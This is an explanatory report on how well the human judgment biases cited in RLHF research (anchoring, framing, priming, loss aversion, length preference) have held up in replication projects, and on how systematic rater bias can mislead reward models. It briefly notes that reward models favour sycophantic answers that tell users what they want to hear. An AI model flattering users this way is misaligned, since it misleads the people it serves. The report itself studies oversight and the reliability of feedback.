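# Which human judgment biases assumed in training AI on human feedback have survived replication

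## What do methods that train AI on human judgments assume about human error?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and later learn to give answers that people approve of. The later stage depends on raters, people who score or compare AI outputs, usually for pay. Raters make mistakes, and AI researchers often explain them with cognitive biases that psychologists have described, many of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Examples include anchoring (a number or impression that comes first pulls later judgments towards it), framing (the wording of a question changes the answer) and loss aversion (a loss weighs more than an equal gain). Since the early 2010s psychologists have repeated many of the original experiments on new and larger groups of people. Some effects were as strong as before, while others shrank or disappeared. It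 is therefore unclear which of the biases cited in AI research still have good evidence behind them, and whether they appear at all when people rate AI outputs.

### Training on raters' judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn raters' judgments into training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, explains that writing example answers by hand is costly, and that a written example doesn't show how it compares with other answers. Judging answers that the AI has already produced is easier, faster and cheaper. So a developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and collects thousands of these comparisons. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how good people would find an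 output. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of the answers that earn a reward. If their judgments contain a consistent mistake, the reward model can learn it and apply it to every answer it scores.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that this procedure assumes each rater has a preference between the answers, the task captures that preference, and pooling the votes of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept this as a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts concern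 contested or unfamiliar questions, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

RLHF also needs raters who can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight, covers methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. In their example, even expert lawyers would take a very long time to verify a legal contract several thousand pages long, but a second AI can point to a few suspect lines that a person can judge quickly. In the simplest arrangement, the AI writes a critique that the rater reads alongside the work. McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that raters with such critiques caught more bugs in code than raters without them.

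Because a critique may itself be wrong, debate has two copies of an AI attack each other's answers in front of a human judge. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Two studies from 2022 found that debate did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy, while a 2023 study found an improvement with strong human debaters but none when the language model GPT-4 replaced them. Critique and debate both reduce how much a person must check, but the person still gives the verdict, so their biases remain. A persuasive explanation can also tempt a rater to defer to the machine. Shah and colleagues therefore treat bias as a problem for every oversight method.

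### The Boltzmann model, with and without a bias term

A formula connects raters' choices to the reward model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the true rewards of answers A and B, meaning how good they really are by the rater's own standards. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability that the rater picks A:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. Raters are therefore equally likely to choose either of two equally good answers, and they choose the better answer more often as its lead grows. The rationality parameter β sets how steeply that probability rises with the lead. At β = 0 raters choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never choose the worse answer. If A leads by 0.5, raters choose it in 62% of comparisons at β = 1 and 88% at β = 4.

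Developers usually give β a single value for all raters and all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that this treats every departure from the true rewards as uniform noise. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single β only rescales the rewards and cannot change which answer scores higher.

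The mistakes that the formula allows are random errors. They point in no consistent direction and shrink when the developer averages many judgments. Whatever positive value β takes, the better answer has more than an even chance with each rater, so a large enough panel will find it. Systematic error behaves differently, because it pushes many raters the same way and survives averaging. The simplest way to represent it is an extra term b:

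P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)) + b)

Suppose that β = 1 and that A is better by 0.5, but B has a feature that raters favour even though it doesn't make the answer better, such as greater length or agreement with what they already believe. If this bias towards B is b = −0.7, the chance that a rater picks the better answer falls from logistic(0.5), or 62%, to logistic(−0.2), or 45%. The effect on a majority vote is much larger than on a single rater, as the following figures show for raters who judge independently.

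| Number of raters | Majority picks the better answer, b = 0 | Majority picks the better answer, b = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% |
| 11 | 80% | 37% |
| 101 | 99% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The bias reverses the effect of hiring more raters, making the majority more likely to be wrong instead of more likely to be right. It also affects the reward model. If raters choose A, the better answer, 45% of the time and a developer fits the formula without b to their choices, the best-fitting reward difference is −0.2, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

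Whether the bias changes the verdict also depends on the size of the quality gap. In this example, the bias reverses the verdict only when the true difference is smaller than 0.7. If A leads by 2, the bias cuts its share of the votes from 88% to 79%, and the majority still correctly prefers A. This agrees with the view of Ghafouri and colleagues that comparisons are safer when the difference in quality is clear.

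It also matters whether a bias depends on an answer's position or on the answer itself. If raters favour whichever answer they read first, a developer can shuffle the order. Answer A then wins 77% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, or 61% overall, which is almost the unbiased figure. Shuffling turns the systematic error into a random one. It doesn't do this for a bias towards length or agreement, because those features stay with the answer in either position.

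Agreement among raters doesn't show which kind of error is present. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes that raters may all agree on a judgment and all be mistaken. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback. A developer can estimate precision by asking for the same judgment several times and measuring the spread. Estimating bias requires a reference, such as items whose correct scores the developer already knows, and there may be none when human feedback is the only source of reward.

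The distinction between random and systematic error seems to matter in practice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing rating data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors should largely have cancelled out in the averages. The shift does not identify a cognitive bias, though, because people who rate inconsistently may also differ from the rest in what they find harmful or how they use the scale.

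Horter and colleagues show a starker effect on a trained model, using artificial labels. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on comparisons in which the biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. The model answered 42% of the test questions correctly before this training and under 2% afterwards. Setting β to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning trains a model toward whatever scores higher, so labels that favored the biased answer only three times out of four still led the model to answer wrongly almost every time.

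Calling a judgment an error also assumes that a correct answer exists. Shah and colleagues define it as what people would endorse on deeper reflection, and Horter and colleagues likewise assume a true preference that bias obscures. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that people always have a true preference. A rater with no preference between two answers still has to choose one, and the formula then assigns the two answers different rewards.

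### Which biases AI papers cite, and on what evidence

Calls to study raters' psychology date back to at least 2019, when Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that aligning AI with human values raises uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments can resolve. OpenAI said in its accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it planned to hire social scientists to work on the problem full time. Many later authors instead used existing findings from psychology.

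The list in Shah and colleagues is a good example because it is so explicit. It contains:

- primacy and recency effects, in which the first or last item counts for too much;
- egocentric bias, a tendency to judge from one's own point of view;
- self-enhancement, or too favourable a view of oneself;
- acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes;
- risk aversion;
- myopia, or short-sightedness in judgment.

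Each entry cites a psychology source. For self-enhancement it is a 1993 study of negotiators, for acquiescence a 1991 paper on how people cope with survey questions, and for risk aversion prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. None of these three sources is about rating AI outputs. The paper says only that such biases "could influence" raters, which is fair.

Shah and colleagues give a fuller argument in two cases, sycophancy and length. Egocentric bias might lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and this might explain why reward models favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have also observed reward models scoring longer answers higher, for which Shah and colleagues consider three explanations. Raters may value informative answers, which happen to be longer; they may like length for its own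 sake; or they may rely on the rule that longer is better when they are tired or unmotivated. Only the last two would count as rater error, and researchers cannot distinguish them from the first using the reward model's scores alone.

Metz and colleagues write that human judgment is highly susceptible to biases "such as base rates, priming, asymmetry", and expect these to show up in feedback. Base-rate errors come from ignoring how common something is in general, and priming means that an incidental cue alters a later response. They cite no psychology source for that sentence. For asymmetry, the tendency to give more positive than negative ratings, they do cite work on people giving feedback to learning machines. *Bridging the Gap* cites similar work on what it calls positivity bias. This evidence is closer to RLHF than most, although the people in those studies trained agents through praise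 and criticism rather than by comparing two pieces of text.

The same survey offers weaker evidence for anchoring. It suggests that raters who see a text in isolation may overlook better alternatives and rate it too highly. This is reasonable, but the 2021 study the survey cites addressed a different question, which was how AI explanations affect the performance of human-AI teams.

Further claims come from research on crowdsourcing, in which many people do small paid tasks online. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) adapted a 12-item checklist that Kahneman and two co-authors had written for business decisions. The adapted items include anchoring, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits an existing belief), overconfidence and loss aversion, with priming as part of a wider item on liking. They assume that what holds for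 executives also holds for crowd workers, arguing that cognitive biases are general patterns of human behaviour. They can point to direct evidence for some items. Earlier experiments had found that crowd workers' relevance judgments shift when they see other workers' judgments or receive information about an item in stages. After applying the checklist to three years of papers from a crowdsourcing conference, they concluded that biases may affect most such studies and that researchers rarely assess them. Their count covers tasks where bias was possible, whether or not it distorted the results.

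Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, apply these ideas to text labelling. Instructions may prime raters for or against certain content, information presented in stages may anchor them, and not knowing a study's purpose may trigger an ambiguity effect, a reluctance to choose when information is missing. The paper presents no new data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is more guarded about a related idea, calling it "plausible and testable" that working conditions alter raters' state and therefore their labels.

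Horter and colleagues begin with the Linda problem of 1983. Most people who read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They then discuss anchoring among physicians, but the clinical evidence they cite is a simulation study of conversations between language models. For the general claim that cognitive biases affect human feedback, they cite D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, whose abstract names no cognitive bias. The abstract describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, and focuses mainly on how developers select raters and instruct them in what counts as good. Instructions can themselves cause systematic error. If a guideline misdescribes the goal, every rater who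 follows it will err in the same direction, even if their reasoning is sound.

| Bias | Cited by | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | *Bridging the Gap*; Draws and colleagues; Gautam and Srinath; Horter and colleagues | Crowd workers judging relevance; studies of people working with AI |
| Framing | Ghafouri and colleagues; Horter and colleagues | Choice experiments from 1981 |
| Priming | Metz and colleagues; Draws and colleagues; Gautam and Srinath | One paper from 2012 |
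| Order, primacy and recency | Ghafouri and colleagues; Shah and colleagues | Psychology papers from 1992, 2006 and 2020 |
| Egocentric bias and self-enhancement | Shah and colleagues | Psychology studies from 1977 and 1993 |
| Acquiescence | Shah and colleagues | A 1991 paper on survey answers |
| Risk and loss aversion | Shah and colleagues; Horter and colleagues; Draws and colleagues | Mainly prospect theory |
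| Myopia and impatience | Shah and colleagues; Horter and colleagues | Papers from 2023 and 2025 |
| Positivity | Metz and colleagues; *Bridging the Gap* | People giving feedback to learning agents |
| Preference for length | Shah and colleagues; Metz and colleagues | Behaviour of AI systems and reward models |
| Answers without an opinion behind them | Ghafouri and colleagues | Surveys from 1964 onwards; two RLHF datasets |

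The section on human biases in Shah and colleagues, the main text of Horter and colleagues and the short paper by Gautam and Srinath all cite psychological findings without mentioning whether later studies reproduced them. So do the passages where Metz and colleagues, *Bridging the Gap* and Draws and colleagues introduce their biases, and the review of framing and order effects in Ghafouri and colleagues. A reader would conclude that priming and anchoring are equally well supported.

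### Three uses of a cited bias

How much this omission matters depends on how a paper uses the bias. Most of these papers cite human bias as a reason for developers to design rating tasks with care, and that argument can hold even if one of the biases cited fails to replicate. Gautam and Srinath recommend clear guidelines, a varied group of raters and regular quality checks, which would be sound advice even if priming had no effect. But a developer who spends a limited budget guarding against incidental cues has less left to address other problems, such as raters' preference for confident answers.

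Developers can also build a bias into the training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. KTO, a 2024 method by Ethayarajh and colleagues, does this with loss aversion. More generally, Shah and colleagues mention that a developer could model how biased people choose, then use the model to work backward from their choices to what they really value. The direction and size of the bias both matter here, because correcting for a bias that raters do not have introduces a systematic error. Suppose that raters prefer a longer answer in 62% of comparisons because it truly is better by 0.5. A developer who believes that length inflates raters' judgments by 0.7 will subtract that amount and conclude that the longer answer is worse by 0.2. This error is as large as the one in the earlier example, even though the raters were right this time. Good benchmark results for such a method would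 not show that people have the assumed bias, since an objective can train a model well for reasons unrelated to the theory that inspired it.

The remaining use of bias research is to simulate raters, as in an experiment by Horter and colleagues. They took two collections of questions that other researchers had written to provoke biased answers, one with 205 questions on eight biases and the other with about 30,000 test cases on 30 biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one. For the smaller collection, a language model picked the option that best fitted the named bias. They then marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons, and tested whether lowering β for suspect labels could make the training succeed anyway.

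These preferences are all simulated, and the three-to-one ratio is an assumption, which the authors varied between one-to-one and five-to-one. At each setting, the same ratio applies to every bias, so anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what it has already cost) and the gambler's fallacy (expecting luck to even out) mislead the simulated raters equally often. The authors defend overriding people's stated preferences by saying they do so only where "long-running psychological experiments" have shown people to choose less rationally. That defence depends on the strength of the experiments behind each bias, but a uniform ratio doesn't allow for some experiments being weaker than others.

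## What does it take for a finding to survive replication?

In most experiments on cognitive biases, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, change one thing for one group, such as the wording of a question, and compare the answers. To put different experiments on one scale, they divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The result is the effect size, d. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and 71% at d = 0.8.

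### Why published effects can be false or too large

Small experiments can produce large differences by chance. Suppose a bias has a true effect of d = 0.2 and a team tests it on 20 people per group. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With groups this small, the observed d has to reach about 0.64 to be significant. Only about one team in eleven will find an effect that large in the right direction, and every team that does will overstate the true effect at least threefold. If only that team publishes its result, readers see only the exaggerated figure.

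Journals seem to favour statistically significant results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers and estimated that about 90% of their 3,066 results were significant. Small studies of modest effects would be very unlikely to produce significant results that often without some selection.

Flexible analysis can also make an effect appear where none exists. A team that measures five unrelated outcomes has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the experiment influences none of them. Excluding participants whose data don't fit, or stopping the study when the results look good, raises that chance further. Honest researchers can do all of this, because each choice can seem reasonable after they have seen the data.

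A preregistered direct replication deals with all three problems. The new team repeats the original procedure as closely as it can on many more people, which reduces chance differences. It also publishes its analysis plan before collecting data, so it can't pick the most flattering analysis later. Some journals review the plan and commit to publishing the study whatever the result. But a direct replication also repeats any flaws in the original design. If the original question confused people, it will confuse the new participants too, and as Tyner and colleagues point out, the same misleading result can then appear twice.

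### Three large projects

The first Many Labs project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Every participant did the same experiments in a web browser, in random order. Ten effects replicated consistently, one received weak support, and two, both priming effects, did not replicate. This is a high success rate, but the organisers had chosen short, simple experiments and included some effects that already had a good record.

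In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested 28 effects on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. They divided the effects into two sets, so that most effects had about 7,000 participants. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and had the procedures peer reviewed before collecting data. Fifteen effects (54%) were significant in the original direction, while nine were in the opposite direction. The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

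Both projects tested effects that people had nominated or picked. Tyner and colleagues instead drew papers at random from 54 journals, as part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Practical limits restricted which studies they could repeat, and they completed replications for 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The success rate was 49.3%, and almost the same for psychology alone. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The share of the variation in one quantity that goes with another is the square of the correlation, so it fell from about 6% to 1%. For an experiment with two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a fall in d from about 0.52 to 0.20.

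SCORE gives the best general estimate of the three, but its success rate is not the probability that anchoring or framing is real, because psychologists have had decades to retest many of the biases that AI researchers cite.

How much effects shrink in replications may matter more for models of raters than how often they replicate. Raters mostly make choices, and the natural measure of an effect on choices is the odds ratio. If 60% of people choose an option in one condition and 50% in the other, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The bias term b in the extended Boltzmann model is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so the earlier example of b = −0.7 roughly halves the odds that a rater picks the better answer.

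A common conversion multiplies d by 1.81 to get this logarithm. The median original effect in Many Labs 2 then corresponds to a bias of about 1.09, and the median replication effect to about 0.27. With β = 1, the larger bias would mislead a big panel whenever the better answer led by less than 1.09, while the smaller one would do so only when the lead was below 0.27. A developer who took the size of a bias from the original paper could therefore make a correction about four times too large.

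### When has a replication succeeded?

In the success rates above, a replication counts as successful if it finds a significant effect in the original direction. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 measures, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay within the replication's confidence interval, the range of values that fit the new data. Large samples make that range narrow, so a real effect that is half its published size usually fails this test. So does an effect that turns out larger than before, as several anchoring questions did in Many Labs 1. The highest rate came from testing the old and new data together. That method includes the original result in the evidence for its own replication, so it is reliable only if nobody selected the original for being significant.

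Whether a finding replicates also depends on sample size. Klein and colleagues found that with 50 people per group, only a third of the Many Labs 2 effects they could assess this way would still have been significant. Many of the surviving effects were too small for an ordinary experiment to detect reliably.

A failed replication can also miss a real effect. The median SCORE replication had 545 participants, and a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance in only about 65% of samples that size. Replication Index, a blog on research credibility, notes that a 50% success rate could mean that most of the original effects are real but exaggerated, or that half are false and the rest solid. Large tests of individual effects are more informative. A test with 7,000 people would detect an effect of d = 0.1 almost every time, so when Many Labs 2 found no effect, any remaining effect is probably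 tiny.

### Does it matter who takes part?

RLHF raters are often online workers rather than students in a laboratory, but Many Labs 2, by Klein and colleagues, found little sign that biases differ between the two groups. Of its 125 samples, 46 took part entirely online. Only one of the 28 effects differed significantly between laboratory and online samples, and that effect was zero overall. Across all the samples, the effect being studied strongly predicted the size of a result, while the sample it came from barely predicted it at all (0.782 and 0.004, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction).

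Some researchers explain failed replications by differences in the participants or the setting. For 12 of the effects in Many Labs 2, the original authors or other experts named in advance the conditions that might be necessary for the effect to appear. The predicted pattern appeared clearly for one effect and partly for two more.

Experiments on paid online workers have replicated about as well as laboratory studies. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks where the original studies had also taken place. They replicated 54% of them. Effects averaged 45% of their original size overall and about 70% in the successful replications.

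Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence*, analysed 176 replications by graduate students and found that they were somewhat less successful when a study moved from the laboratory to the internet, perhaps because some procedures did not adapt well. Participants' nationality may matter more for some topics than for others. For 35 hypotheses about social class, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* reports replication success rates of 56% in the United States, 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. Most of the original studies were American.

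The fact that raters work online is a poor reason to dismiss a well-replicated bias, or to hope that one that failed to replicate will reappear. Differences in the task may matter more. Participants in Many Labs 2 spent about half an hour on a series of unrelated puzzles and questions, without the guidelines or long runs of similar items that raters often have.

### The problem of a single example

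Repeating an experiment in dozens of places does not show that the effect holds with other materials. Monin and Oppenheimer raised this objection to Many Labs 1 in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, although their own finding had replicated well. In their experiment, people imagined entering a room and seeing a man roll three dice. Those who pictured three sixes thought he had been rolling for longer than those who pictured two sixes and a three did. The effect was significant in 30 of the 36 samples, but every sample used the same dice story, so the result might not extend to a lottery or a horse race. By their count, nine of the other twelve effects also depended on a single story or set of materials.

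Monin and Oppenheimer had more confidence in another of their experiments, which one laboratory ran with 16 different situations. The effect was strong in some situations and absent in others, but it held on average.

In *Theory Building Through Replication*, their reply to this and other commentaries, Klein and colleagues conceded the main point, that they had tested one version of each effect and could draw no conclusions about other versions. But they defended direct replication as a way to improve theories, because a theory should specify in advance which changes to an experiment will matter. They had also updated materials that no longer made sense. For example, the original researchers had attributed a quotation to either Thomas Jefferson or Lenin, and Klein and colleagues attributed it to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden.

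The student replications suggest that the objection matters in practice. Boyce and colleagues scored each replication from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Studies with several stories or items per condition averaged 0.59, while those with only one averaged 0.36. The two kinds of study also differ in other ways, so the number of items may not explain the whole gap. The concern is especially serious for RLHF because a reward model learns from thousands of different prompts, and a bias that depends on one particular story will affect few of them.

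### Do judgment findings hold up better than social psychology?

Anchoring, framing and loss aversion belong to the study of judgment and decision-making, which has a better reputation than social psychology. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) summarised 39 completed replications. *Conceptual replication study of fifteen JDM effects* (Sobkow, Surowski and colleagues, 2022) adapted 15 effects for 202 Polish participants, changing the language, the currency and some details. In social psychology, *Psychology, replication & beyond* reviews a special issue of *Social Psychology* on well-known findings whose truth was uncertain.

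| Findings tested | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classic judgment and decision findings | Feldman | 23 of 39 succeeded (59%), 3 partly; 6 inconclusive, 7 likely failures |
| Judgment and decision effects, adapted for Poland | Sobkow and colleagues | 7 of 15 succeeded (47%), 5 partly; 3 failed |
| Cognitive psychology, student replications | Boyce and colleagues | Average success score 0.58 |
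| Social psychology, student replications | Boyce and colleagues | Average success score 0.36 |
| Prominent but uncertain social psychology findings | *Psychology, replication & beyond* | 3 of 13 succeeded (23%) |

Judgment findings probably replicate more often, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the projects chose their effects differently and used different standards of success. Only Boyce and colleagues compared two fields by the same method, and their cognitive category is broader than judgment and decision-making. Cognitive and social studies also tend to differ in design, which may explain part of the gap between the fields. Experiments that put the same people through both conditions averaged 0.65, against 0.36 for those that compared separate groups.

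The field a bias comes from is a weak guide to whether that bias will replicate. In Many Labs 2, one framing effect replicated at well under half its original size and one anchoring effect did not replicate. Researchers' predictions are a better guide. Before the Many Labs 2 results were known, researchers bet on which effects would replicate, and the betting prices correlated at 0.755 with the outcomes. In the study by Holzmeister and colleagues, 10 of the 12 experiments that traders rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 4 of the 12 they rated least likely. AI researchers choosing which biases to cite could learn a good deal by asking psychologists which ones they expect to replicate.

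### Four verdicts and a separate test

No single success rate or measure settles whether a bias is sound, so it makes sense to look at both the direction and the size of the effect in the largest replications available. There are four possible verdicts:

- Survived: the effect replicated near its original size, or larger.
- Shrank: the effect replicated but was much smaller.
- Failed: large replications found no effect in the original direction.
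- Untested: nobody has carried out an adequate replication.

Telling the first two apart takes some judgment because original estimates are often very imprecise. For one effect in Many Labs 1, the original d was 0.86, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.14 to 1.57. A bias that shrank in replication can still do harm, since even a small systematic error can decide close comparisons.

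Whether the effect transfers to people rating AI outputs is a separate question. The most direct test would be to show raters real pairs of answers and randomly vary the suspected cause without changing the answers. For anchoring, some raters might see another person's score before giving their own. The test would need many different prompts, for the reason Monin and Oppenheimer give, and researchers should report how far the verdicts move so that a developer can estimate b. To test for a bias towards a feature of the answer itself, such as length, researchers would have to vary that feature while holding quality constant, which is harder.

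An effect may survive every replication and still be irrelevant to raters, because nothing in their task triggers it. Raters may also show a bias that psychologists have never studied in that form, in which case the relevant evidence comes from studies of rating.

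## Do numbers and suggested answers seen first pull later judgments towards them?

Psychologists have tested anchoring in at least three forms, though AI papers usually cite it as a single bias. The number people see first can be a hint about the right answer, a number that happens to be nearby, such as one in a product's name, or an openly arbitrary number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number. Hints have large effects that replicate well. Nearby numbers have had no detectable effect in large studies, and experiments with arbitrary numbers have produced conflicting results.

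### Numbers offered as hints

In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities. Some students just gave an estimate. Others first said whether the quantity was more or less than a certain number, the anchor. Without an anchor, the median estimate for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. It was 300 miles after an anchor of 70 miles, and 1,500 miles after an anchor of 2,000 miles.

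Klein and colleagues repeated four of these questions in the first Many Labs project and collected over 5,000 answers to each. Their one change was to tell one group that the United States has fewer than 50,000 births a day and the other that it has more than 100, instead of asking whether it has more or fewer than 50,000. Both statements are true. On all four questions, the anchor shifted the estimates significantly in each of the 36 samples.

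| Question | Median answers in 1995, low and high anchor | Mean answers in Many Labs 1, low and high anchor | Effect size (d) in Many Labs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per day in the US | 1,000 and 40,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 2.42 |
| Height of Everest, in feet | 8,000 and 42,550 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 600,000 and 5.05 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 1.79 |
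| San Francisco to New York, in miles | 2,600 and 4,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 1.17 |

The gap between the two groups narrowed on every question, yet all four effect sizes are above 0.93, the figure for the original study as a whole. This can happen because the effect size, d, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. For births, the gap fell from 39,000 to 23,500. An effect size of 2.42 then implies a standard deviation of about 9,700, whereas the original figure of 0.93, if it held for this question, would imply about 42,000. The new wording probably explains some of the difference in spread, because people who are told that the true number is below 50,000 will not answer 200,000, as they might if they had only compared the number with 50,000.

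The two effect sizes also come from different calculations, so the difference between them doesn't show that anchoring has become stronger since 1995. Klein and colleagues note that the original figure averages correlations across 15 questions in a test-retest design, while theirs compares separate groups. The raw shift is more useful to a developer because it is in the same units as the ratings.

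Participants who heard the low bound guessed about a third of the true figure, which is roughly 10,000 births a day, and those who heard the high bound guessed more than twice the true figure. A true bound is information that people are right to use, but both bounds fit the true figure, so a well-informed person would give the same answer after either one. This form of anchoring replicated, although the replication used a stronger hint than the original study.

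The wider literature also supports the anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds an average effect of 0.825, which stays large after corrections for publication bias. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collected 88,914 individual estimates from 96 studies. It found no difference in the size of anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and the rest. Anchors also affect decisions about damages and prison terms. A summary from Palo Alto University gives the average effect in legal studies as 0.58 with a control group and 0.91 without one, and reports some signs of publication bias.

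These averages can't be used to estimate the bias in a particular rating task, because about 94% of the variation between results in the largest meta-analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. One cause of such differences is how unsure people are. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) reports 11 preregistered experiments in which 3,552 people gave estimates such as the number of dots in a picture or a price for a hotel room. Larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, and anchors influenced them more. Anchoring should therefore be worst on the items that raters find hardest, where their judgments are already least reliable.

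### Numbers that happen to be nearby

Critcher and Gilovich claimed in 2008 that a number can shift people's estimates even when nobody asks them to think about it. They asked 207 people what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17 (d = 0.30).

In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues asked 6,826 people the question. The average answers were 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17, so d fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The original researchers had used pen and paper because they feared that the number keys on a computer might act as cues. Eleven replication sites therefore used paper too, and the effect there was −0.01.

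*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) reports three more studies with the same basic method. Incidental numbers had no significant effect, but ordinary anchors had a robust one, so the null result does not mean that participants were immune to anchoring or paid no attention. Shanks and colleagues concluded that people probably have to think about a number explicitly before it can anchor them. Incidental anchoring, which some researchers regard as a kind of priming, has failed to replicate.

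### Arbitrary numbers and prices

In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. The students first said whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Those with higher digits offered considerably more for every product. The students had to consider this number, but it contained no information about what the products were worth.

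Later attempts have given mixed results:

| Study | Source of the number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues, 2010 | Social security number | Similar to the original |
| Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012 | Dice rolled in front of participants | No effect |
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | Phone number | Weak signs for two of three products, none significant |
| Ioannidis and Offerman, 2020 | Dice rolled by participants or for them | No effect |

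A number may be more obviously meaningless when people see it come from dice than when it comes from an identity number. But both dice studies also asked people for a selling price instead of a buying price, so the dice may not be the reason. The 2017 result comes from only 30 people.

Anchoring may also depend on whether real money is at stake. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* found that anchors made a substantial difference when people imagined buying, but not when a payment rule gave them a reason to state their true valuation. Raters are closer to the hypothetical case, since they don't bear the consequences of the answer they choose. However, the evidence on incentives is inconsistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with weaker anchoring, but its earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes a preregistered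 experiment on 1,968 people in which incentives made no difference.

Arbitrary numbers influence later judgments less than early experiments suggested, if at all. Most later price experiments found weaker effects than the early ones, and the meta-analysis also found reduced or no effects for random numbers.

### Why do anchors work?

Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. If so, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formal model, tested it in four studies with 898 participants and found that time had no such effect. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, but still think some theory of adjustment is the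 most promising approach.

According to a rival theory, selective accessibility, asking whether Everest is taller than 40,000 feet makes people think of reasons why it might be that tall, and those reasons are still in mind when they give their own estimate. This theory is also in doubt. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate one of its key results, and Bahník found in 2021 that anchors did not bring matching examples to mind.

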